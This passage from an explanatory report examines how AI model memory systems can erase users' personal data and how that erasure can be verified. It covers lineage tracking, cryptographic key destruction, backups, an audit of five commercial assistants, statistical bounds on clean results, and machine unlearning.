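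The search index holds another copy in its embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent what each passage means. A trained program can turn these numbers partly back into text. Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost Vectors*, tested databases that store embeddings and found that they usually mark an embedding as deleted without erasing it from disk. From the deleted embeddings of 98 biographies of living people, the researchers recovered 25.5% of the names and 46.4% of the places. They recovered almost nothing from real intensive care notes, which are full of medical shorthand, so the risk depends on the type of text. An attacker needs the raw files, which a dishonest employee or a leaked backup could provide.

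Finally, other messages may reveal the deleted fact. Suppose the woman with epilepsy deletes every record that mentions her diagnosis. Her history might still include a neurology appointment, a reminder to take tablets twice a day and a question about when she can drive again. The assistant didn't derive any of these from the deleted records, so a search for copies of those records won't find them.

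### Following the lineage

To find the copies, the system needs a lineage, a record of which items each memory was made from. Ohrimenko built a system called DeLLM that keeps one. For each new question it retrieves up to five relevant earlier messages, shows them to the model, and records that the reply depends on them. In the Paris example, a deletion works like this:

1. The user asks DeLLM to delete "I live in Paris", and it finds message 1.
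2. It looks up every reply that the model wrote with message 1 in view, which gives messages 2, 4 and 8.
3. It looks for anything that the model wrote with one of those replies in view, and repeats this until it finds nothing new.
4. It removes all four messages. The user's other messages stay, as does a reply to an unrelated question.

Ohrimenko tested this with 100 invented people, each of whom told the system ten facts about themselves and later asked it to forget one. Before the deletion, DeLLM correctly answered every question about the facts to be forgotten. Afterwards it answered 2.5% of them correctly, close to the 1 to 2% that a model with no memory got right by guessing. It still answered questions about the other facts correctly. When users simply told a model with an ordinary memory to forget a fact, it still answered 96 to 98.5% of the questions about those facts correctly.

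Searching for similar text was a poor substitute for the lineage. In a smaller test with 20 of these people, a system that deleted every message resembling the request matched DeLLM only when it also deleted very loosely related messages. Its accuracy on the facts people wanted to keep then fell from 100% to about 26%.

DeLLM shows the model only a few old messages, which can make its answers less accurate. On a set of 100 existing conversations, it answered 69 to 79% of questions correctly, compared with 76 to 84% for a model that saw everything, though it did better than that model on a much longer history. The restriction is necessary because if each reply drew on the one before it, as in most chat programs, every reply after a deleted message would derive from that message and have to be deleted too.

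The experiments also specified exactly what to delete, but real users are vaguer. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Forget When Asked?*, gave six memory systems 135 deletion requests in ordinary language. No system fully met more than 1.5% of them. To pass, a system had to keep the information hidden even when asked trick questions, preserve unrelated facts and remain able to learn similar new ones. Some systems couldn't delete anything and stored the request as another message. Another deleted facts that nobody had asked it to delete, including the user's street address. Ohrimenko suggests that the system show the user everything it is about to remove and ask for confirmation, as computers do before deleting files.

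### What counts as a source

A company has to decide which items to record as the sources of a memory. The strict rule is to record everything in the model's context when it wrote the memory. A looser rule is to record only the items that software estimates mattered. Ameur and colleagues tried a version that recorded the three items with the closest embeddings. It deleted far fewer memories than the strict rule would, but it failed to delete some that mentioned a secret's subject.

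The strict rule is safer because nobody can reliably tell which parts of a prompt influenced a sentence. It also requires no access to the model's internals, since the software that assembles the prompt can record what it included.

Small gaps in the lineage can leave many derived items in use after a deletion. *MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that withdraws every affected item as soon as a source is deleted. With a complete lineage, none of the affected items stayed in use, compared with 70 to 90% in six existing memory systems. Randomly removing 1% of the links from the lineage left 17.7% of the affected items in use, and removing 5% left 61.8%. A single missing link can hide everything further down the chain, so a company that guesses at the lineage of an old memory store can't promise complete deletion.

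### Why copies are easier to erase than clues

Two studies seem to disagree about how well a thorough deletion works. In *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, a 2026 study from the software company Workday, Chen, Zhang and colleagues hid random codes such as XQ7-VIOLET-3829 in chat histories, and an assistant condensed each history into key facts or one-sentence summaries. After the researchers removed the codes from the original messages only, they could still get the assistant to reveal them in about 20% of cases.

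Deleting the original made no measurable difference, although the result after deletion makes it look 80% effective. The assistant revealed about 20% of the codes both before and after the deletion, because most had never made it into the summaries.

The researchers then tried three ways of cleaning the summaries too. They rewrote the summaries from the cleaned messages, removed the code everywhere and dropped any entry left empty, or replaced the code with "REDACTED". The assistant revealed none of the codes in any of the three cases. This part of the study used only 50 histories, so a failure rate of a few percent could have gone unnoticed.

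Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) got much worse results in *MEMCUT*. They designed 456 secrets and placed them in 15 fictional histories, which averaged about 2,900 messages over one to three months. One or more messages stated each secret openly, and about eight others contained clues to it. No single clue was enough to work out the secret, but a model that saw them all could do so 96 to 99% of the time.

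The researchers tested five memory designs with four language models. They measured residual recovery, how often deleted information can still be obtained or inferred from what remains, by giving the model all the surviving clues and asking a multiple-choice question:

| What the system deleted | Residual recovery |
|---|---|
| The open statement and everything derived from it | 85–99% |
| The same, plus the ten messages most similar to the request | 48–86% |
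| The same, plus ten messages that a language model chose from twenty candidates | 39–76% |

Even with ten extra deletions, the systems mostly failed to find the right messages to delete. With the right choices, it would have taken three extra deletions on average, and never more than five, to make a secret impossible to work out.

In one case, a user asked the assistant to forget that their company had hired a firm owned by the wife of the company's chief financial officer. This could be inferred from four facts: the company hired the firm, a certain woman owned it, she was married to a certain man, and he was the chief financial officer. Two messages supported each fact, so the system had to delete both messages for at least one fact. When it considered twenty candidate messages, they included only two of the eight relevant ones, and those two supported different facts. It deleted both,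 but all four facts still had a supporting message. With fifty candidates, it found and deleted both messages about the marriage, so the connection could no longer be inferred.

The results differ mainly because of the kind of secret used. Nobody can infer a random code from a dinner reservation, so deleting every copy of the code erases it. A fact about someone's life usually has other effects, which the user may have described in separate messages. The lineage links a message to what the model made from it, but the clues in *MEMCUT* were the user's own messages and had no link to the one that stated the fact openly.

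The studies also measured different things. Chen and colleagues questioned the assistant and counted only exact copies of the code, whereas Zhang and colleagues gave a model all the surviving clues. A thief with the whole memory store would first have to pick those clues out of thousands of messages. The researchers also designed every secret to leave a trail, so their percentages don't show how often ordinary disclosures do.

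A company can therefore promise to erase a memory and its copies, but it can't honestly promise that nobody will ever work out the fact. It would be better to show the user likely clues and let them choose which to delete than to delete more clues automatically, since each clue is also a message the user might want, such as a restaurant booking.

Retention limits also help here. If ordinary messages expire, the clues eventually disappear even if nobody ever recognised them as clues.

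### Destroying the key

DeLLM uses lineage to identify what to delete, but Ohrimenko allows the system to mark those messages as unavailable instead of physically removing them. This is only suppression or logical deletion, and someone who obtained the files could still read the messages.

Cryptographic erasure encrypts each memory and later destroys the key, so nobody can read any encrypted copies that survive on old disks. But if every memory has its own key, destroying the key to a message leaves a summary derived from it readable.

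Ameur and colleagues designed a system called Linera in which the key to a derived memory depends on the keys to its sources. In simplified form:

*key(summary) = H(key(message 1), key(message 2), ..., own secret)*

*H* is a mathematical function that mixes its inputs into a key, which only someone with every input can compute. Linera computes the summary's key when needed, so it doesn't have to store the key permanently. Once Linera destroys the key to message 1, nobody can compute the key to the summary or to a profile entry made from it, so Linera can erase both without having to find them. The summary also has its own secret, which lets a user erase a mistaken summary without losing the messages behind it.

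The message keys come from one master secret through a branching tree. The master secret produces two secrets, each of those produces two more, and the secrets at the 32nd level serve as keys. To forget a message, Linera discards every secret on the path from the master secret to that message's key and keeps the secrets that branch off the path. These can still produce all the other keys, but not the discarded one.

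The researchers then simulated an attacker who had every stored file and the current keys. They counted a secret as recovered if the attacker could read it, use its embedding to pick it out from 100 similar sentences, or find its subject in a derived memory.

| Method | Recovered, small model (of 35) | Recovered, larger model (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| Logical deletion | 35 | 70 |
| Separate keys | 22 | 67 |
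| Linera, guessing the sources | 3 | 13 |
| Linera, strict rule | 0 | 0 |

The attacker recovered 22 secrets despite separate keys and could read the exact secret in 14 cases. In others, the attacker could read only the subject, such as the existence of a new door code.

Linera's zeros are expected, because it makes unreadable everything the model wrote while a secret was in its context. The researchers also give a mathematical proof, assuming the encryption is sound and the old keys are really gone. More surprisingly, separate keys helped little with the larger model, which copied most of the secrets into its notes.

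### The survival calculation

Linera also deletes many harmless memories. To forget 35 messages in the smaller test, it erased 526 items, including every summary the model had written with any of those messages in its context.

Suppose an assistant writes a memory from *f* messages, and users later delete a random share *p* of all messages. Each message survives with probability 1 − *p*. The memory survives only if all of its sources do, so its chance is about

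*(1 − p)^f*

If deleting a message also erases every memory derived from it, and users delete 5% of their messages, a memory made from 20 messages has about a 36% chance of surviving (0.95²⁰). Almost two-thirds of such memories would therefore be erased.

| Messages behind each memory | Survive if users delete 1% | Survive if users delete 5% | Survive if users delete 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 96% | 81% | 66% |
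| 20 | 82% | 36% | 12% |
| 100 | 37% | 0.6% | Almost none |

Real summaries can have even more sources, because a new summary also depends on all the sources of any old summaries the model read while writing it. In the test with the larger model, the average memory depended on about 180 messages, and deleting 1% of messages erased 73% of the memories. When the same model wrote short notes from four messages at a time and didn't read its old summaries, deleting 1% erased only 3.8%. The short notes also led to better answers, even before any deletion.

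Short notes tend to repeat secrets word for word. In a comparison using 11 secrets and separate keys, the attacker recovered all 11 from notes that each covered two messages, but only seven from summaries of whole sessions. A company should therefore switch to short notes only if deleting a memory also deletes everything derived from it.

The formula assumes random deletions, but a retention schedule deletes messages by age and type, so a company can plan for them. If all the sources of a summary expire on the same day, the summary can expire with them. The assistant should therefore write separate summaries for different classes of memory and, above all, keep health details out of summaries about anything else.

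### Deleting or rewriting a mixed summary

Suppose a summary covers the woman's epilepsy, her job and her fondness for swimming, and she deletes the memory of her epilepsy. Deleting the whole summary is safest, but it also removes two facts she wanted to keep.

Redaction worked for Chen and colleagues because a random code can't be guessed from the surrounding text. It is riskier for a diagnosis, because a summary reading "has [REDACTED], needs regular sleep and can't drive at the moment" still gives a good hint of the condition and shows that she wanted something hidden.

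Rewriting the summary is better if the original messages about the job and the swimming still exist. The model should work from those messages, without seeing the old summary. If it edits the old summary instead, its input includes the diagnosis, and the new version is also derived from the deleted message.

Ameur and colleagues found that rewriting notes after a deletion restored the quality of the larger model's answers, which they scored by how many words the answers shared with the correct ones. The score fell from 27.8 to 13.8 after they deleted 1% of messages, then returned to 27.9 after the model rewrote its notes on 169 sessions. The rewriting took 19 minutes on one graphics processor. The expense would be noticeable for a company with millions of users, but it could rewrite summaries in batches overnight.

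Zhao and colleagues had much less success. Even when their system attempted every possible repair after a deletion, it restored only 24.6% of the candidates in one set of tests and 5.5% in another. This was because many of the items were agents' records and stored outputs that needed the deleted source as input. The stored result of a single search, for example, can't be rebuilt once the search is deleted, whereas a summary of many messages can usually be rebuilt from those that remain.

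In either case, the company should stop using the old summary before rewriting it. Zhao and colleagues found that skipping this step roughly halved the repair time but left every affected item available until the repair finished. If the rewrite fails or too few sources remain, the summary should stay deleted.

### Backups

A company makes backups so that it can recover lost data, but it must not recover a deleted memory. Chakraborttii and colleagues could reconstruct text from deleted embeddings in both a backup and the live database.

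Encryption makes it much easier to erase a memory from backups. The company can leave old backups alone and destroy the key, which makes the copies in all of them unreadable at once. The user wouldn't have to wait up to six months, as with Google's backups.

However, this works only if the backups don't contain the key. Chakraborttii and colleagues warn that an ordinary delete command in SQLite, a widely used database, can leave the key recoverable in the file, so they recommend storing keys in special hardware. Linera's guarantee likewise covers an attacker who steals the current keys but not one who finds earlier keys.

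A company has to back up its keys, because losing them would destroy every user's memories. It could store these backups separately and keep each one for, say, a week. The deletion deadline would then be one week, even if the encrypted data lasts longer. Any copy that a court has ordered the company to preserve needs its own key, or deleting the original key would destroy that copy too.

Without such encryption, the company should keep a list of deleted items outside the backup and delete those items again whenever it restores old data. The list should contain only identifying numbers, since including the deleted content would preserve it.

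### Copies in model weights and other services

If the company also trained a model on the chat, it has to remove the information from both the memory store and the model's weights. In an experiment in *MEMOREPAIR*, changing only the weights left 83.4% of later actions relying on the invalidated information, because the stored items were still available. Repairing only the store stopped this reliance but left the model's trained knowledge almost unchanged. *Can Agents Truly Forget?* (2026) similarly reports that five of six models altered to forget certain facts recovered some of the answers when given access to their stored memory.

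Information that has left the company is harder to erase. If the woman's assistant mentioned epilepsy when it searched for a swimming pool, the search provider may have kept the query. Xie and colleagues note that details an agent has forgotten may remain in temporary stores, logs and outside services, but they didn't test any of these. Ohrimenko also leaves open how to record an agent's use of other software in the lineage.

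A company can at least record what its agent sent, to which service, and which memory it came from, so that it can send deletion requests to those services when the user deletes the memory. Ding and colleagues similarly treat an agent's outside effects as part of its persistent state, because someone must be able to trace them to the record that authorised them. The GDPR already requires the company to tell recipients about an erasure, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort.

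The company can't always force an outside service to delete the information, so it should show the user which services received it and which have confirmed deleting it. It can also send less information to begin with. A search for "swimming pool with lifeguards" would have served the woman nearly as well, and the outside service would have had no diagnosis to delete.

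## Checking that deletion happened

When a company has finished erasing a memory, it will probably tell the user that the information is gone. For the woman who deleted her epilepsy diagnosis, this could mean any of three things, and each needs different evidence:

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Who can get that evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The record is gone from the store | A search of the company's databases, indexes, summaries and backups | The company, or an auditor or regulator with access to its systems |
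| The assistant no longer uses it | Answers to the same questions before and after deletion, and from an account that never had the information | Anyone with an account |
| Nobody can recover it | A serious attempt to recover it from raw files, old keys and model weights | A specialist with full access, and only up to a stated level of effort |

Any of these can be true while another is false. For example, suppression can stop the assistant from using the diagnosis while the record is still there. Even if no copy is left, someone might work out the diagnosis from her other messages.

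The woman herself can check very little. She can open the memory page, which may be incomplete, and ask the assistant. Specific questions work better than broad ones. In the *FORGETMENOT* audit, Jarin and colleagues found that asking ChatGPT what it remembered about the user turned up 31% of the facts they had planted, while asking about each fact separately turned up 71%. She should therefore ask, for example, whether the assistant knows of any illness she has. She should avoid asking whether it has forgotten her epilepsy, because that puts the diagnosis into a new chat, and the assistant could save it again.

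An outside auditor can ask far more questions than she can, but normally needs the company's permission to look inside its systems. The GDPR lets EU data protection authorities demand access to the personal data a company holds, and to its premises and equipment, without its permission. They could therefore test all three claims if they had the staff and expertise.

### What the audit of five assistants found

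Jarin and colleagues tested the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika, a companion chatbot. They invented two people and gave each 83 personal attributes, including an address, an income, illnesses and drug use. In June and July 2026, their software spent around 400 hours holding about 3,800 conversations with the five assistants.

In the tests of ordinary use, the invented people mentioned these facts while getting help with everyday tasks and never asked the assistant to remember anything. In a second set of tests, they pasted in a text, such as an email, that contained the facts along with phrases like "remember this", and then asked for help with the text.

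The researchers first deleted the chats but left the assistants' memory in place, to see what the assistants had stored. They counted an attribute as stored if it appeared on the memory page or the assistant revealed it when asked directly. They then deleted everything they could, waited 48 hours and asked again.

| Assistant | Attributes stored after ordinary use | Attributes on the memory page | Answers revealing the fact, memory kept | Same, after complete deletion | After complete deletion, pasted-text tests |
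|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 80.7% | 39.8% | 35.0% | 26.7% | 28.3% |
| Copilot | 39.8% | None | 24.8% | 23.8% | 1.9% |
| Replika | About 59% | 38.6% | About 26% | 13.4% | 17.8% |
| Claude | 31.3% | 25.3% | 10.1% | 0.6% | 5.0% |
| Gemini | 33.7% | None | 10.3% | 0% | 7.9% |

The two approximate figures for Replika are calculated from the averages for all five assistants. The first two columns count attributes and the last three count answers, so an attribute that an assistant revealed in only one of three attempts counts fully as stored but adds little to the share of answers.

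On average, asking an assistant about each attribute directly revealed 21 percentage points more of the 83 attributes than its memory page did. Copilot had the widest gap, at 35 points, and Claude had none. ChatGPT had stored 67 attributes, but its memory page listed only about half of them, so a user who deleted entries one at a time would miss the rest.

Deletion worked much better in some assistants than in others. After ordinary use, it stopped nearly all the direct answers from Claude and all of them from Gemini. It reduced ChatGPT's direct answers by only about a quarter, and ChatGPT could still reveal that one of the invented people had ulcerative colitis and had been approved for a work visa. Replika revealed mental health information in about 69% of the answers on that subject.

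Complete deletion in Copilot made almost no difference after ordinary use, but in the pasted-text tests it cut the share of revealing answers from 33.3% to 1.9%. The researchers used the same controls both times and don't explain why the results differed. Deletion may have failed or been slow to take effect in some of the accounts. Microsoft replaced the Copilot app for personal accounts in August, so these figures may not describe the current app.

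The researchers also tried less direct prompts, some of which pressed the assistant to answer. These prompts recovered some deleted information from all five assistants, including Gemini after ordinary use, where direct questions had recovered none.

### How much weight the audit can bear

The 48-hour wait is too short to show that a company broke its own deletion deadline. OpenAI, for example, allows itself 30 days to clear deleted chats from its systems. But a user who deletes everything can reasonably expect the assistant to stop mentioning it immediately, and the assistant shouldn't keep using deleted information just because it is still on the servers. Repeating the questions after 31 days would show whether the information eventually disappears.

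An assistant might also guess a fact correctly. To prevent this, Jarin and colleagues chose unusual values, such as a rare chronic illness in a young adult, and used an older language model, GPT-2, to check that the values were hard to predict. This works well for a rare illness or a long number, but less well for gender or marital status, which have only a few common values. The audit lacked the usual remedy, a control account that has never received the facts. If such an account gave the right answer 2% of the time, the auditor would know that a 2% rate after deletion was no sign that the assistant had kept the facts.

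Errors matter most for the lowest figures. With 83 attributes, two people and three attempts at each question, every percentage for direct questions comes from about 498 answers, so Claude's 0.6% is about three answers. Another AI model, GPT-4.1, judged whether each answer revealed the fact. It agreed with human judges 99% of the time, so it could easily have misjudged three answers in 498. ChatGPT's 26.7% is about 133 answers, far too many to be explained by the judge's errors, and an assistant would rarely guess a work visa approval.

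Asking questions also can't show where the surviving copy was. The researchers deleted ChatGPT's chats and saved memories, but they don't mention separately clearing the summary that ChatGPT makes from past chats. The answers might have come from that summary, a search index or a temporary server copy. OpenAI could find out by checking what text its software had added to the prompt, but outsiders can't see that text.

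Some details of the deletion are also uncertain. Gemini's option to delete all memories was missing when the researchers looked, so they followed Google's instructions for deleting chats instead. They describe the deletion steps for every other assistant except Replika. They also used only two invented people in their tests, so the results can't show how often deletion fails for users in general.

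### What a clean result proves

After ordinary use, Gemini's answers to direct questions revealed nothing. A low chance of a revealing answer could easily have produced the same result, so it doesn't show that the chance was zero.

Suppose each answer has a probability *p* of revealing a deleted fact, and the answers are independent. The probability that *n* answers in a row reveal nothing is

*(1 − p)^n*

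The highest value of *p* that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result is the one that would produce it only 5% of the time. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 gives

*p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call the result a 95% upper bound.

| Questions asked, none revealing a deleted fact | 95% upper bound |
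|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A company that asks 300 such questions and recovers nothing can say that the recovery rate is below 1%, but not that it is zero. For the 50 chat histories in Chen and colleagues' test of cleaned summaries, the upper bound is almost 6%.

For Gemini's 498 answers, the formula gives an upper bound of 0.6%. That is too low, because the answers weren't independent. The researchers asked each question three times, and if a fact is gone, asking again adds little. Counting each fact once for each invented person leaves 166 questions and raises the bound to 1.8%.

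The number of accounts tested matters even more than the number of questions asked. If a software fault stops deletion from working in one account in a hundred, asking 10,000 questions of an account where deletion works will never reveal it. To show that deletion fails in fewer than 1% of accounts, an auditor needs to test about 300 accounts and find no failures. If the auditor tests only two accounts and finds no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 78%.

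A test also has to be able to find the information before deletion, or finding nothing afterwards means little. *SMS* (2025), a paper on checking whether a model has forgotten its training data, requires a valid check to detect the data before removal and no longer detect it afterwards. With memory in place, Gemini revealed the fact in only about 51 of the 498 answers. Only those answers could show an effect of deletion, so a fairer calculation uses *n* = 51, which raises the upper bound to about 6%. Gemini's result is still good, but it is much weaker evidence than "0% of 498" suggests.

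Finally, the bound covers only the kind of question the auditor asked. Zhang and colleagues, who studied secrets that leave clues in other messages, measured how much ordinary questioning can miss. In one test, they deleted the message that stated each secret and ten more messages picked out by a language model. The assistant then got 10% of the secrets right when questioned, but the same model got 44% right when given all the clues still in memory. An auditor who only questioned the assistant would have missed about three-quarters of what someone could still work out.

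### Looking inside the company's systems

An auditor with access to the company's storage can check directly whether a record is gone. For example, the auditor can open several hundred test accounts without telling the company which ones they are, mention unusual facts in them, delete the facts and wait for the company's deletion deadline to pass. The auditor then searches the databases, indexes, summaries and backups for remaining copies, and can tell the company exactly where any were found so that it can fix the fault.

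A search for a memory's exact words will miss a paraphrase in a summary or the numbers that represent the memory in a search index, so the auditor also needs its lineage, the record of what was derived from it. Ding and colleagues tried out a test of how well agents govern what they store, and found that current memory software doesn't expose all the information such a test needs. Missing information also made it hard for the police to delete custody photographs.

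Test accounts can't reveal every failure in real accounts, which may be years old and have passed through several versions of the product. So the auditor should also randomly sample real deletion requests and search for the ID numbers of the deleted records. If the company kept those numbers, the auditor can do this without reading anyone's chats.

Logs are easier to inspect than whole databases, but they are weaker evidence. Software can link log entries mathematically so that nobody can alter an old entry without leaving a trace. *Right to History* (2026) describes a system that does this for the actions of AI agents. The system records what an agent claims to have done but does not check that the claim is true. A log entry reading "deleted record 4711 on 3 June" would therefore prove that the company's software wrote the entry and that nobody changed it later, but the record could still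 be in the database. The log is nevertheless useful for finding requests that the company never acted on, or acted on late.

### Deletion receipts

A company could also give the user a receipt. *SuperLocalMemory 4.0* (2026) describes memory software for AI agents that produces one in four steps:

1. It lists every store that holds data about the fact, and records that each one has to erase it.
2. It adds a marker for each fact that it is about to delete.
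3. Each store deletes its entries and returns a statement that it has done so.
4. The software searches each store again, and then seals the receipt with a code that depends on the receipt's contents and a secret key.

The receipt is much better than an ordinary log entry because the software searches a second time and records the deletion as incomplete if anything is left in any of the stores. But it can search only known stores, and it doesn't erase backups or copies on other machines. A company that had forgotten a copy could issue an incorrect receipt in good faith.

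The seal also gives the user limited protection, because anyone who holds the secret key can make a valid one. If the company holds the key, the seal protects the receipt from other people's changes but not from the company's. A digital signature would be better, because anyone could check it with a public key and the company couldn't later deny having issued the receipt. The signature still wouldn't guarantee that the contents were true. It would mainly help in a dispute, for example if the woman's diagnosis appeared in a data breach a year after the company signed a statement that it had been deleted.

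A statement about deletion can also be true when a company makes it but misleading later. Ramesh (2026), in *What a Deletion Certificate Covers, and Where It Expires*, studied a type of memory that gives each stored item a weight. Removing an item with a weight of zero doesn't change the current answer. But in an example with three items, adding a new one later gave the zero-weight item an effect again when the calculation included the full history. To count a record as deleted, a company therefore has to remove the record itself, even if it has no influence today.

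### Secure hardware

Some processors can run a program in a sealed area that even the owner of the computer can't read. The chip can also sign a statement identifying the program running there, a process called attestation. If the company publishes the program's code, an outsider can compare it with the signed statement and confirm that the server is running that code.

*MemTrust* (2026) proposes running an assistant's whole memory this way. The program deletes memories by cryptographic erasure, using a separate key for each memory. The paper argues that physical deletion from large indexes and logs is "nearly impossible to verify in a cloud environment", because the user can't see how many copies exist.

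For this to convince an outsider, the published code must be the only thing that ever had the key. Attestation can show that the program destroys its copy, but not whether the company had already exported the key or saved the user's message before it reached the sealed area. The user also has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and someone competent has to read the code.

A mathematical proof that a computer carried out a calculation correctly would remove the need to trust the chip. *VET Your Agent* (2025), which compares ways of proving what an agent did, found that such proofs still take far too much computation to be used for running large models. Deletion is a much smaller calculation, so proofs of it may become practical sooner. They would have the same limitation, though, since a proof that a program deleted one copy can't show that no other copy exists.

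### What the standards for wiping disks offer

Organisations that throw away or resell old computers already have to show that the data on them is gone. The best-known American guidance is *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (SP 800-88), from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The second revision, published in September 2025, defines sanitisation as making access to the data "infeasible for a given level of effort".

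AI companies should copy this wording, because nobody can show that no possible attacker could recover a piece of information. A company can show that someone with its current files and a month of computing time couldn't recover a deleted memory, and it should state those conditions in its promise to users.

The guidance also distinguishes verification from validation, which people often confuse. Blancco, a company that sells erasure software, describes verification as confirming that the operation finished successfully and validation as confirming that the data is gone. A database message saying "1 row deleted" is verification, while searching the disk for the row afterwards is validation. By these definitions, most of what an AI company could easily show its users, such as a confirmation message or a log entry, is only verification.

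However, the guidance deals mainly with disks and other equipment that an organisation is about to discard or reuse. The company's database of memories stays in use, and wiping the disk to remove one memory would delete everyone's. The sections on cryptographic erasure are more relevant, because they cover how to destroy encryption keys and when an organisation may rely on keys that someone else manages.

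*Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, July 2025 draft) also assumes that the organisation can correctly identify where its information is, which is the hardest part of the job. For assistant memory, this requires a complete inventory of the data and its lineage. A company could follow the guidance perfectly on the disks it knows about and still miss a summary in another database.

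### Why information in model weights is harder to check

These checks work only if the information is in a file or a database. If the company also trained a model on the woman's chats, traces of her diagnosis may be spread through the weights, where an auditor can't search for them and there is no key to destroy.

The usual standard for deletion is a model that never had the data. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of ways to verify unlearning, distinguishes exact from approximate unlearning. Exact unlearning must produce a model indistinguishable from one trained without the deleted data. The simplest method is to retrain the model from scratch, which takes too much computation to do for every request. Another method reduces the computation by splitting the training data into parts and training a separate small model on each, so that the company has to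 retrain only one after a deletion. Approximate unlearning adjusts the existing model until it is close to a retrained one, or behaves like one.

Exact unlearning is fairly easy to audit if the company keeps good records, because the auditor can check that the data wasn't in the new training set. With approximate unlearning, the auditor has to test the model, and the result depends on which test is used. Xue and colleagues describe research in which the same model passed one test and failed another. They also warn that companies might publish only the tests their model passed. An auditor should therefore choose the tests before the company does the unlearning.

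### How unlearned facts come back

The best recent evidence on personal details comes from Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*. They invented 400 people, each with a birth year, blood type, postcode and social insurance number, and trained two language models until both had memorised all these details. They then tried to remove some of them with five unlearning methods.

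One of the models appeared to have forgotten the postcodes completely, because it produced nonsense when the researchers asked for them. But with full access to the model, they recovered nearly 97% of the postcodes. The unlearning had suppressed the postcodes by making the model avoid the right answers, but it had not removed the information about which answers were right.

Hu and colleagues included the control that the audit of commercial assistants lacked. They trained another model without the details and tested it the same way, and its results stayed close to chance, so the information they recovered must have come from the training. The 97% figure comes from the worst case, in a test with only five people's postcodes, so it isn't typical. One of the five methods resisted the simplest attempts at recovery, although a more thorough search still did better than random guessing. Settings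 that made recovery harder also tended to make the model worse at everything else.

Ordinary changes to a model can undo unlearning too. Companies often round a model's weights to compress it and make it cheaper to run. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) reports that models which had unlearned a set of news articles retained about 13% of the original model's knowledge of them before compression and about 54% after strong compression. Hu and colleagues found that compression alone brought back few of the private details in their study, so the effect seems to depend on the kind of information. An auditor therefore has to test the version that users get, and test it again if the company compresses it further.

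### Tests that can refute a claim but not prove it

Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, turned the comparison with a retrained model into a guessing game. They divided some of the training data into batches, trained a model on a random half of them, and then used an unlearning method to remove that half. An auditor examined the resulting model and guessed which batches it had been trained on. After perfect unlearning, the auditor could only guess at random, so guesses that were reliably better than chance over many trials showed that the unlearning had left traces.

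They express the result as a number, ε (epsilon), which limits how different the unlearned model can be from a retrained one. For anything an observer might see,

*probability with the unlearned model ≤ e^ε × probability with the retrained model*

and the same holds with the two models exchanged. If ε is 0, the observer can't tell the models apart. If it is 0.1, nothing can be more than about 11% likelier with one model than with the other. The game gives a lower bound on ε, so a high result proves that the unlearning was poor.

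Two methods with mathematical guarantees had very low bounds, so the game gave no reason to doubt them. Several popular methods without guarantees often had bounds above 50, which makes the limit meaningless because *e*^50 is a 22-digit number.

A low bound doesn't prove that the unlearning worked, since a better auditor might have guessed more accurately. A clean result from 300 questions has the same limitation. The game also requires training the model many times. Sarmasarkar and colleagues could do this with small models trained on pictures and on Shakespeare, but nobody could afford to do it with the model behind ChatGPT.

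Auditors can also examine a model's internal workings. Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, found that image models can pass tests of their outputs while their internals are essentially unchanged. Their test examines the internals and caught nearly all such cases, but it assumes that the company gives the auditor the same model that it gives its users. Attestation could confirm that the model on the company's servers is the one the auditor examined.

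For assistant memory, checking the training data is much easier than checking the trained model. An auditor can use ordinary database searches to look for facts from test accounts that had training turned off, and to confirm that deleted chats are missing from the next model's training data. These searches don't help with models the company has already trained, so the company should also tell users when it will retire those models and delete their weights.
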